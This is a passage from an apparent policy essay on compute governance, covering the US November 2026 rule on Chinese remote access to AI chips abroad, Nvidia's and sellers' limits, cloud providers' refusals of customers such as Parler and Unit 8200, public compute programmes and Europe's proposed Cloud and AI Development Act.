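Very fast physical measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from computers to recover the design and weights of AI models, so an inspector's probe could expose the secrets of the company it monitors. But the inspector may not need such detailed recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was nearly as accurate when they kept only one reading in 256, though it is unclear how coarse a recording would have to be to protect a model.

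## The US rule on remote access: withholding compute by law

To keep compute from a particular group of customers, a provider has to know who its customers are, but not what they are computing. The United States now requires data centres in much of the world to exclude customers in this way. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed an American licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to large amounts of computing power. Earlier American rules withheld chips from Chinese buyers, but this is the largest attempt so far to stop customers from using chips that other companies hold.

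### How Chinese companies rented chips they could not buy

Before the rule, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips that American law stopped it from buying, because the Commerce Department had advised in 2009 and 2014 that the export rules did not cover cloud computing. A company in Shanghai could send its data to Indonesia, train a model there on Nvidia's newest chips and download it, without any chip entering China.

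Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, gives two examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, agreed to rent 15,000 B200s, which are also Blackwell chips, from a Japanese cloud company in a $1.2 billion deal. Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's creator, have also trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Many Chinese customers there have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

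Chinese companies could also rent chips in the United States. Less is known about these rentals, but Tan thinks most Chinese companies preferred to rent in other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily on US soil.

Nobody publishes a full count of overseas rentals. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that they make up 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of the overseas demand is in Southeast Asia, which would put that region's share at roughly 15% of China's total computing power.

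Garcia Herrero also estimates that about 32% of working data centre capacity in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand has a known Chinese owner or tenant. The share would be 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. The gap is this wide because people outside the industry know little about who uses these data centres.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress tried to regulate these rentals first. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced a revised version in 2025, and the House passed it in January 2026.

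The bill would change the legal definition of an export to include remote access to compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, could then require licences for cloud services as it does for shipments. It could also seek civil and criminal penalties against providers that broke the rules, including providers in the United States. The bill would not ban any rentals by itself, because the bureau would first have to write rules.

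The Senate had not passed Lawler's bill by early December 2026. On 4 December, the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among the laws that might follow the November rule. The AI Overwatch Act, which is due to be added to the annual defence bill, also covers remote use of chips in foreign data centres, so Congress may regulate foreign rentals without passing Lawler's bill.

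### Who needs a licence

The administration acted without waiting for the Senate. The bureau released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. As an interim final rule, it is in force while the bureau collects public comments, and the bureau may still revise it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

The rule requires a licence to export an advanced AI chip, ship it between foreign countries or transfer it within one, if the sender knows that the chip is going to a data centre that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A licence is also required if the data centre will give that much access to companies from Macau or from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The bureau decides on applications case by case.

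Suppose a Japanese provider buys 4,000 B200s for Japanese customers, which does not require a licence under this rule. A year later, it wants to rent some of them to a Singaporean company that counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shanghai. The provider does not need a licence to rent out 300 B200s, with a combined TPP of 10.8 million, but it does need one for 400, with a combined TPP of 14.4 million, even though the chips never leave the building. Morrison Foerster explains that the change in use is enough to require a licence, including when the provider bought the chips second-hand.

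The provider cannot avoid the limit by putting 300 chips in one building and 100 in another if the two are "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether the rule would treat them as one, and whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

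The nationality test is simpler than a full investigation of ownership, but it could miss some companies with Chinese ties. A Chinese start-up that moved its headquarters to Singapore and had no parent company in China might no longer need a licensed provider, even if its staff and investors stayed the same. The rule does require data centres to check customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, so a provider should at least notice such a company.

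Providers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". Some chips that were on their way to a customer when the rule took effect can be delivered without a new licence until 21 December.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, programs that choose which products or videos to show each user. The bureau considers them less of a threat to national security than advanced AI models. Without the exemption, Chinese online shops and social media companies would need licensed data centres to serve foreign customers.

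This part of the rule depends on what the customer is computing, so it is harder to check. ByteDance runs a recommender system for TikTok and also develops language models, and the same chips can do both kinds of work. A provider that detected training could not conclude that the customer was training a language model, because developers also train recommender systems. The provider would need the customer's account of the work, evidence to support it, and a way to notice if the work later changed.

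### The threshold in chips

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the numbers it uses, so a chip does not have a higher TPP just because it uses shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, the same as an H200. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips a customer can access, so the threshold of 12 million is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so about 330 B200s reach the threshold.

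The table compares the threshold with the INF Tech and Tencent deals and with two smaller cases from earlier sections, the start-up with 256 H100s and the servers that an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China sought in 2024. It treats INF Tech's Blackwell chips as B200s. The last column shows how long each set of chips, running at 40% of peak speed, would take to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the European Union's threshold for models with systemic risk.

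| Rental | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Days to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start-up** | 256 H100s | 4.1 million | 0.3 | 1,140 |
| **Smallest rental of H100s over the limit** | 758 H100s | 12 million | 1 | 386 |
| **University institute** | 4,000 A100s | 20 million | 1.7 | 232 |
| **INF Tech** | 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 | 56 |
| **Tencent** | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 | 9 |

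Both deals are far above the threshold, but Tencent's chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 86 days, while INF Tech's would need about a year and a half. Tan argues that INF Tech had enough chips to adapt an advanced model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. That seems too strong, since the clusters that leading developers now reserve are roughly 10 to 20 times as large as INF Tech's, but INF Tech would certainly have been slow to train one.

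The threshold is much lower than the one Egan and Heim proposed for identity checks. A Chinese customer with 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Garcia Herrero writes that the limit covers almost any AI data centre with Chinese customers. The rule does not cover small rentals, and Shenzhen University's $28,000 purchase appears to have been one.

Counting chips is easier than adding up the operations they perform, because a provider doesn't have to measure how busy they are. But the count also ignores how long the chips are rented. A Chinese company that rents 758 H100s for one day exceeds the limit with about 18,000 chip-hours, while one that rents 700 for five years stays under it with more than 30 million.

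A customer could also split its purchases, for example by renting 700 H100s from each of ten providers. No provider would exceed the limit, although the chips would have a combined TPP of about 111 million. If the customer connected all ten sites to train one model, the bureau might treat them as linked, but each provider would have to know about the others.

### Chip licences for five more countries

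The second part of the rule depends on where a chip is going. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau says have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. They need one even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

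Companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries are exempt only from the licence for the country, and only if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). Microsoft can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian company building one there needs a licence for the same chips. An American company would still need a licence for the data centre to rent those chips to ByteDance above the threshold.

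The bureau says it will watch for countries whose governments tolerate evasion. It could restrict imports from those countries, require more licences for chips, or put companies on the Entity List. The bureau also makes it harder for chip designers in countries subject to the licence requirements to have advanced chips made abroad. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration that the government never enforced.

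### Regulating the chip and not the service

The bureau regulates the chip according to its end use, which in this case is serving Chinese customers in a data centre. Renting out computing time is still not an export in itself, although news reports often describe the rule as treating remote access as one. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule greatly narrows the advice of 2009 and 2014 without fully overturning it.

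This method can apply to data centres abroad because American export law covers many foreign-made products that depend on American technology. It covers Nvidia's chips even when a Taiwanese factory makes them and a Malaysian company owns them. Unlike many export rules, this one does not exempt foreign goods that contain only a small share of American parts, so a company cannot avoid it by building the chips into a server abroad.

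The rule is weakest against data centres that already have their chips. If the chips' ownership and use don't change, there may be no new transfer for the bureau to license. That could explain why the rule threatens such data centres with restrictions on future exports, rather than simply with a penalty for continuing to serve Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the bureau's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", and providers that relied on the old advice have an interest in contesting them.

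The method does not work well inside the United States either. According to Tan, selling a chip to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company's parent is foreign. The bureau therefore has few ways to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia. Nanos and colleagues wrote after the rule took effect that Chinese companies could still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by giving the bureau power over the cloud service itself.

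The rule's origin was also unusual. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The bureau still issued the rule under its own name and has to enforce it.

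### Nvidia's limit and its sellers' refusals

Nvidia began restricting rentals before the government did. In early November, the *Financial Times* reported that the company was telling cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers (Stan, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, 2026). According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), Nvidia issued no official document, and its sales staff and regional offices passed on the limit orally. The limit applied to customers everywhere, not only in Asia.

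Reports differ on what the limit measures. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as a share of revenue, while later reports describe it as a share of GPUs. If Chinese customers rent 45% of a provider's chips and pay 30% more per chip than everyone else, they bring in about 52% of its revenue. The provider would then meet the limit if it applies to GPUs but exceed it if it applies to revenue.

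After the rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia's chips went further. Two people told CNBC that sellers would not supply a neocloud if it planned to rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies (Stan, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, 2026). For a provider with 10,000 H100s, the three limits are very different:

| Limit | H100s it can rent to Chinese companies |
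|---|---|
| **Nvidia's limit, if it applies to GPUs** | 4,900 |
| **The American rule, without a licence** | 757 |
| **The sellers' condition** | None |

The sellers' condition excludes even rentals that the government allows. A seller has reason to be this cautious because it cannot easily see what happens after delivery, and a customer that starts with 500 chips may later ask for 1,000. A complete ban is also simpler to check than a share or a threshold, and a seller loses little by refusing a neocloud while chips are scarce.

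Nanos and colleagues relay reports that companies have been even more cautious. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and the server makers Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Banks put loans for some data centres on hold. These measures also affect local companies that have no Chinese customers. Less than two weeks after the rule took effect, Faisal reported that Nvidia had asked neoclouds for their customer lists, which could eventually let Nvidia distinguish between companies with and without Chinese customers.

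### The first effects

The rule disrupted business within days. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's findings, reports that companies have delayed or cancelled AI cloud business worth $12.58 billion since the rule. The figure does not separate delays from cancellations, and some of the delayed contracts may go ahead if the bureau grants licences.

Sellers have put thousands of Nvidia B300s on the market, many of which were meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Asian data centres are seeking American customers instead, and the price of renting a B300 fell by about 7% in a month, according to Stan. Because compute is rival, capacity that Chinese companies lose can go to someone else. The rule therefore affects who gets the chips much more than how many are in use.

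Chinese companies can respond by using more compute at home, where they have enough data centres but too few good chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts in China, compared with 56 in the United States and about 15 in the rest of Asia and the Pacific. Garcia Herrero reports that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform 55% to 75% below an H100. At that level, it would take between 76,000 and 136,000 Chinese chips to match the peak speed of Tencent's 15,000 B200s, before counting losses from connecting so many.

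Chinese chipmakers would also struggle to make that many quickly. They share the limited capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, with makers of phone and car chips. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and keep running finished models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This would make sense if they can split the work of answering users among many small rentals, each below the threshold.

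Smuggling is another possible response, because the rule makes a chip inside China more valuable to a company that can no longer rent one elsewhere. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China, where no foreign provider can turn them off. If they were all H100s, at 10.2 kilowatts for every eight, that would be about 1.2 million chips.

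### The security case

Supporters of the rule argue that it makes little sense to stop a Chinese company from buying a chip and then let it rent the same chip. The bureau says it wants to prevent several military and intelligence uses of advanced AI, including weapons development and cyber-espionage. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, welcomed the rule as an important step in protecting America's lead in AI.

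Remote access is not enough for every military purpose. For example, a drone that has to make decisions on a battlefield needs a chip on board. But a developer can train the drone's model in a rented data centre and copy it to the drone later, so the objection to remote training applies wherever the model runs.

The rule also gives the United States more bargaining power. In January 2026 the government began considering applications to sell H200s to China. Permission to buy an H200 is worth less to a company that can rent a faster B200 in Malaysia, so restricting rentals makes the permission more valuable. Tan adds the commercial argument that Chinese developers who train on American chips compete with American developers for customers. Nvidia, by contrast, has long argued that foreign developers who use American chips become dependent on American technology.

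How much the rule slows China depends on how much of the lost compute China can replace. If China lost all the overseas compute in the Institute for Progress's estimate and replaced none of it, its total compute would fall by 23%. If that total otherwise doubled every year, the loss would set China back by about four and a half months. The effect on training could be greater, because the rented chips are often newer than those in China and are grouped in large clusters. It could also be smaller, because the bureau may grant some licences and Chinese companies can still rent chips in the United States.

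### Lost visibility

One argument against the rule is that rented chips let the United States watch what Chinese companies are doing. Cloud providers generally say they do not inspect their customers' work, but American intelligence law can compel American providers to hand over information about foreigners abroad. If Chinese developers move to Huawei chips in China, the United States loses this source of information.

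The argument is strongest for data centres in the United States, which the rule mostly does not restrict. It is weaker for a Southeast Asian company that rents Nvidia chips to ByteDance, because American agencies have less legal power over a foreign provider. Tan warned in May 2026 that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. That shift would defeat a policy of withholding compute, but it might help a policy of monitoring how Chinese companies use it. The US government has not publicly said which policy it would prefer.

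Tan's article also presents cloud controls as a threat that the United States can use only once. According to the article, the government should have saved them for a time when Chinese AI was more dangerous, and acting early would push China to make its own chips sooner. The controls are less final than this suggests, because the bureau can approve more or fewer licences as circumstances change. But a Chinese company that has rebuilt its software for Huawei chips may not return when the rules are relaxed.

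### Retaliation and the cost to other countries

China has threatened countermeasures, and it has effective ones. When the United States extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, including those in American weapons, according to Tan. Both sides then suspended their measures under a one-year truce, which ends on 10 January 2027, according to Garcia Herrero.

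The new rule took effect less than two months before the truce runs out. It came out on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). The two governments could bargain over data-centre licences. If they do, Chinese companies' access to compute will depend partly on negotiations about magnets and tariffs.

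Other countries bear much of the rule's economic burden. Data centres in Southeast Asia have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023, by Garcia Herrero's count, and local banks provided the largest known share, 31%. Bridge and DayOne, two operators with close ties to ByteDance, hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators. They may lose their main tenant and, unlike American companies, they need licences for new chips. The rule could also affect countries outside the region, since companies are reviewing deals in Japan and the rule may cover ByteDance's data centres in Finland.

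Tan warns that these burdens could push data centres towards Chinese chips, which come without American conditions. China cannot supply many yet, because it does not have enough for its own companies. The risk will therefore be greater in a few years than it is now, and it depends on how quickly the bureau approves licences for customers with no ties to China.

### Enforcement with a small bureau

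The bureau has to judge licence applications from five more countries, review data centres around the world, and read monthly reports on exports to American companies. Tan notes that, according to the US Government Accountability Office, the bureau already struggled to enforce the controls on physical chips. It has no staff inside a Malaysian data centre who can count the chips assigned to each customer.

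Most of the checking will therefore fall to providers and sellers, who have records that the bureau lacks but also have reasons not to scrutinize a good customer. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company whose missing GPUs featured in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Such sales are hard to detect because an inspector has to find out who is using the chips, as well as confirm that none are missing.

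The threat to cut off future supplies helps the bureau because it does not require an inspector or a foreign court. The threat works best on a provider that plans to grow and needs every new generation of Nvidia chips. A provider that has already filled its data center and has a Chinese tenant on a seven-year contract has much less to lose.

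## Who decides who gets compute

Under the November 2026 rule, the US Commerce Department decides which data centres abroad may serve large Chinese customers. Companies make most other decisions about who gets compute, usually without a government telling them to. A provider can refuse a customer under its own terms of service, or because sanctions or export rules require it. A chip seller can refuse to supply a provider, as Nvidia's sellers reportedly do with neoclouds that plan to rent to Chinese companies. Public bodies also allocate computing time they have paid for.

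A customer that thinks a refusal was a mistake can ask a court to enforce its contract if the refusal came from a provider, or apply for a licence if it came from a government. A neocloud that hears about a limit orally from Nvidia's sales staff has no written decision to challenge.

### Three refusals

The best-documented refusals by cloud companies did not involve renting AI chips. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in 2021, and Microsoft cut off the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy from email and other software in 2025. The case closest to a refusal to rent chips came later that year, when Microsoft refused an Israeli military unit AI services as well as storage.

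| | Parler, 2021 | Nayara Energy, 2025 | Israeli military unit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Service withheld** | Web hosting | Email, office software and cloud access | Some cloud storage and AI services |
| **Who decided** | Amazon, on its own terms | Microsoft, reportedly to comply with EU sanctions | Microsoft, on its own terms |
| **Evidence** | Posts by Parler's users | Nayara's place on the EU sanctions list | A newspaper investigation and Microsoft's business records |
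| **Notice** | About a day | None, according to Nayara | Seven weeks between the newspaper report and the cut-off |
| **Appeal** | A court refused to restore service | Microsoft restored service before a court ruled | The customer could send Microsoft more information |
| **What the customer did next** | Went offline, then found another host | Withdrew its case | Had apparently already moved its data |

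On 9 January 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend Parler's account the following night. Amazon said it had repeatedly warned Parler about violent posts, and Parler admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. Parler sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach.

Amazon's contract with Parler included a 30-day clause, but the next clause let Amazon end the agreement immediately if it had the right to suspend Parler, which it had whenever it determined that Parler was in breach, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). The judge found that Parler was unlikely to win and refused to order Amazon to restore the service while the case continued. She also pointed out that the constitutional right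 to free speech applies against governments, not private companies.

Amazon had the right to suspend "any portion or all of the Service Offerings", so that right would also have applied to a customer renting AI chips on the same terms. A customer signing a billion-dollar contract can probably negotiate better terms.

On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara, an Indian refiner in which the Russian oil producer Rosneft holds 49.13%, and Microsoft then suspended its services to the company. Nayara said it had lost access to its own data despite paying for its licences in full. WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) quotes the company's complaint that Microsoft had relied on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. Nayara also argued that the suspension had no basis in Indian law.

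The Delhi High Court formally notified Microsoft of the case on 28 July. By 30 July Microsoft had restored the services, and Nayara withdrew its petition, as Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*. The court therefore never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to stop the services. The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped, but Microsoft did not explain why it restored them.

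### How Microsoft investigated without opening files

On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft (2025) had announced in May that a review found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. After the *Guardian* report, the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, which covered the surveillance allegations.

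The investigators reviewed Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and messages, because its privacy commitments kept them from opening the customer's files. These records supported parts of the newspaper's account, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, because its terms prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians. A provider can sometimes establish a forbidden use from its business records alone, but it may need an outside tip to know where to look. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, acknowledged in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the newspaper's sources had information the company could not access.

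The delay gave the unit time to move its data. It appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. The archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes. Moving that much in a week takes a connection of about 106 gigabits per second, which a large customer can get. Israeli officials said the cut-off had not damaged the military's capabilities.

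A customer that loses access to AI chips may find it hard to switch providers. It can copy its model elsewhere, but it also needs a provider with enough free chips, which was hard to find in the shortage of early 2026. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a refusal by one of them could delay a large training run by months. A customer that needs only eight chips would probably find them at another provider.

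Microsoft has since changed how it handles such customers. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* describes stricter reviews before signing national security contracts, periodic checks as a customer's work changes, and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. Checking before the contract starts avoids some of the harm of a sudden cut-off, which can affect people outside the contract. For example, The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk* (2026) reports that Microsoft's restrictions are complicating the American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023.

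### Public compute programmes

Governments can also use their control of compute to give it to people who could not otherwise afford it. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) bases the case for this on the economics of public goods. Compute is a private good, but some of its best uses produce public goods, such as published discoveries. A university that publishes a discovery cannot charge everyone who benefits from it, so it earns too little from its research to outbid a company for chips.

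Nagar and Eaves compared the main programmes in August 2025:

| Programme | Who can use it | How access works | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NAIRR pilot (United States)** | Researchers, teachers, students, non-profits and some small businesses | Government supercomputers and donated cloud credits | About 5,000 H100-equivalents |
| **EuroHPC (European Union)** | Academics, public bodies and companies | Users apply and pay nothing, but companies must publish their results | About €7 billion for 2021–2027 |
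| **AI Factories (European Union)** | Researchers, start-ups and industry | Regional centres linked to EuroHPC | 15 centres planned by 2026, with nine new supercomputers |
| **National computing network (China)** | Universities and companies | Users pay, as for electricity or water | Eight national hubs, alongside more than 30 city computing centres |
| **India AI Mission** | Researchers, students and entrepreneurs | An online marketplace for cloud computing | Still at an early stage |

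The United States also runs two programmes, ACCESS and INCITE, that give scientists time on supercomputers. New York has a consortium called Empire AI for its leading universities. California's proposed public cluster, CalCompute, had not progressed beyond a plan for a commission to study it.

The American pilot is small. Its 5,000 H100-equivalents could supply about 44 million chip-hours a year. Split equally among 10,000 researchers, that would be about 4,400 chip-hours each, enough to run one eight-chip server for 23 days. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using about 240 times as many chips as the pilot has.

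Because the chips are rival, a programme this small has to turn many people away, and its rules determine whom. Most of the programmes select users by type of organisation. EuroHPC also requires companies to publish their results, so some of the compute they receive produces knowledge that anyone can use. A company with a valuable secret will probably rent chips elsewhere. Europe's AI Factories are moving further towards helping industry, and Nagar and Eaves ask whether public compute should serve only those who create public goods.

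A public body that gives out cloud credits chooses who receives them, but the cloud provider still controls the chips. Microsoft and other companies donate credits to the US National AI Research Resource pilot, and researchers who use them are subject to the provider's controls. A government that runs its own supercomputer, as the US Department of Energy does, can grant or cut off access itself.

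### Countries with and without AI chips

Many governments have no large AI data centre to allocate or regulate. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the cloud regions (groups of connected data centres) where customers could rent Nvidia's GPUs from three American and three Chinese companies in October 2023. The six companies had 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered GPUs. China had 27 of the regions with GPUs and the United States had 22.

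Lehdonvirta and colleagues divide countries into three groups. The "Compute North" has chips suited to training AI models, the "Compute South" has chips better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Deserts" have no AI chips in the public cloud. Only the United States and the Netherlands had cloud regions offering the H100, then Nvidia's best chip. Fifteen other countries, including China, had the older A100. The remaining 13, including Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, had nothing newer than the V100 from 2017.

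The same researchers repeated the count in 2025 with three European companies added. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found AI chips in 132 of 225 regions, spread over 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. Brazil was the only South American country on the list and South Africa the only African one.

These counts show where chips are available but not how many there are. A region with 50 GPUs counts the same as one with 50,000, and cloud companies keep their chip numbers confidential. The OECD's *AI compute*, which now uses similar data collected automatically from the companies' public interfaces, has the same limitation.

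Having data centres on its territory does not give a country full control over them. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), distinguish three levels of control: where the data centre is, which country its operator comes from, and which country the chips' designer comes from. Europe looks strong on the first and weak on the second. EU countries had 27 of the 132 regions with AI chips, but The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that American companies operated 87 of the 132 and Chinese companies 39. That leaves six for European companies, so foreign companies must have run at least 21 of the EU's 27.

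A government that hosts a foreign operator's data center is in much the same position as a company that owns a building full of other people's chips. It can stop a computation on its territory by sending inspectors or cutting the power, but it cannot easily make the operator keep serving a local hospital if the operator's home government forbids it. The operator's staff and management software may be abroad, and the chips would be of little use without them. American and Chinese law can also compel companies from those countries to hand over data they store elsewhere.

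Nayara, an Indian refinery, lost its email because an American company acted on a European decision. The November 2026 rule has had similar effects on chip supply. Southeast Asian companies with no Chinese customers have reportedly lost deliveries.

### Europe's proposed cloud law

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The act would also require member states to assess how far their critical public services depend on foreign cloud companies, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.

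The draft sets four levels of protection for cloud services that public bodies buy. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises them:

1. The infrastructure is in the EU.
2. The provider can show that it is independent of countries outside the EU.
3. The provider also meets tests of European ownership, control and staffing.
4. The whole supply chain is transparent and under control, with no interference from outside the EU.

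The first level would not have helped a customer in Nayara's position, because a foreign company can suspend an account wherever its servers are. The third level addresses the operator, but even a European operator needs chips and would probably have to buy most of them from Nvidia, whose sales American export rules can restrict.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to the proposal before it becomes law. Several European organisations support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Some European critics think it is too weak. Warso and Irion (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that it treats dependence on foreign companies as an information security problem and is "likely to preserve the status quo".

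American companies have responded by selling "sovereign" services, which give customers more control over where data is stored and who runs the equipment. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these services increase local control but often only change how a country depends on foreign suppliers. A government that buys one should therefore ask whether the service would keep running if the American company stopped sending software updates.

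### Leaving the decision to providers

When Smith announced the decision on Unit 8200, he wrote that Microsoft was not a government and that, like every company, "we decide what products and services to offer". A provider that can choose its customers can act within a day, as Amazon did, and can refuse work that is legal but harmful.

In *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, Berger (2025) adds that a company may be able to restrain a government when nobody else will. Courts in many democracies defer to the government on national security, and a security agency under pressure to prevent the next attack is unlikely to restrain itself. Berger compares Microsoft's decision to Apple's refusal to unlock a gunman's phone for the FBI.

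Cloud providers are unelected and have interests of their own. Google and Amazon could gain by turning away developers whose models compete with theirs. Parler similarly accused Amazon of acting to help Twitter, but it had almost no evidence, and Amazon did not yet host Twitter's main service. A developer that lost its chips to a provider's own research team would have a more plausible complaint.

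One provider's refusal also has little effect if a competitor accepts the customer. Berger warns that if companies often cut off security agencies, the agencies may stop using them, and the companies would then lose their influence.

### Duties to refuse and duties to serve

A law that obliges every provider to refuse the same customers prevents those customers from turning to a competitor. It also gives the decision to government officials, who have access to intelligence that companies lack and who, at least in democracies, answer to voters.

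Such laws tend to make companies refuse too many customers. A provider that serves a forbidden customer risks a large penalty, while one that refuses a lawful customer usually loses only the sale. Nvidia's sellers may be an example, since their reported condition is stricter than the American rule. A company that operates in several countries may also face conflicting obligations. If Microsoft was right about the EU sanctions and Nayara was right about its contract, Microsoft had to break either European law or an Indian contract.

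Lawmakers could instead require providers to serve customers. Electricity companies in many countries must supply anyone who pays and follows the rules, because households have no other supplier. AI developers that need tens of thousands of connected chips also have few providers to choose from. A duty to serve would protect them from a provider that wanted to weaken a competitor or disliked their politics.

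But an electricity company can normally meet all the demand it has a duty to meet, while a cloud provider might have 1,000 chips and orders for 1,500. The law would then also have to set the order in which customers are served, so the government would end up allocating compute after all. A duty to serve could also force a provider to help a customer it believes is dangerous. The judge in Parler's case gave this as a reason not to make Amazon restore Parler's service.

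A narrower duty would avoid the shortage problem because it wouldn't require extra chips. The law could require a provider to give reasons for cutting off a customer, treat similar customers alike, and let the customer retrieve its data. A right to retrieve data would have addressed one of Nayara's main complaints. If a project is dangerous, though, that data may include a saved model that the provider needs to withhold.

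### Review by a court or regulator

Someone outside the company could review its decisions. Berger suggests that American lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say when a company cuts off a security agency, but warns that government involvement could lead to hasty restrictions on companies. Microsoft let the Israeli defence ministry argue that it had complied with Microsoft's terms, but Microsoft was reviewing its own decision.

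Courts already review some refusals, but mostly to decide whether the provider kept to a contract it wrote itself. A regulator could apply a broader test, such as whether the refusal was proportionate to the risk. It would need technical staff and access to evidence that the provider may have promised to keep private.

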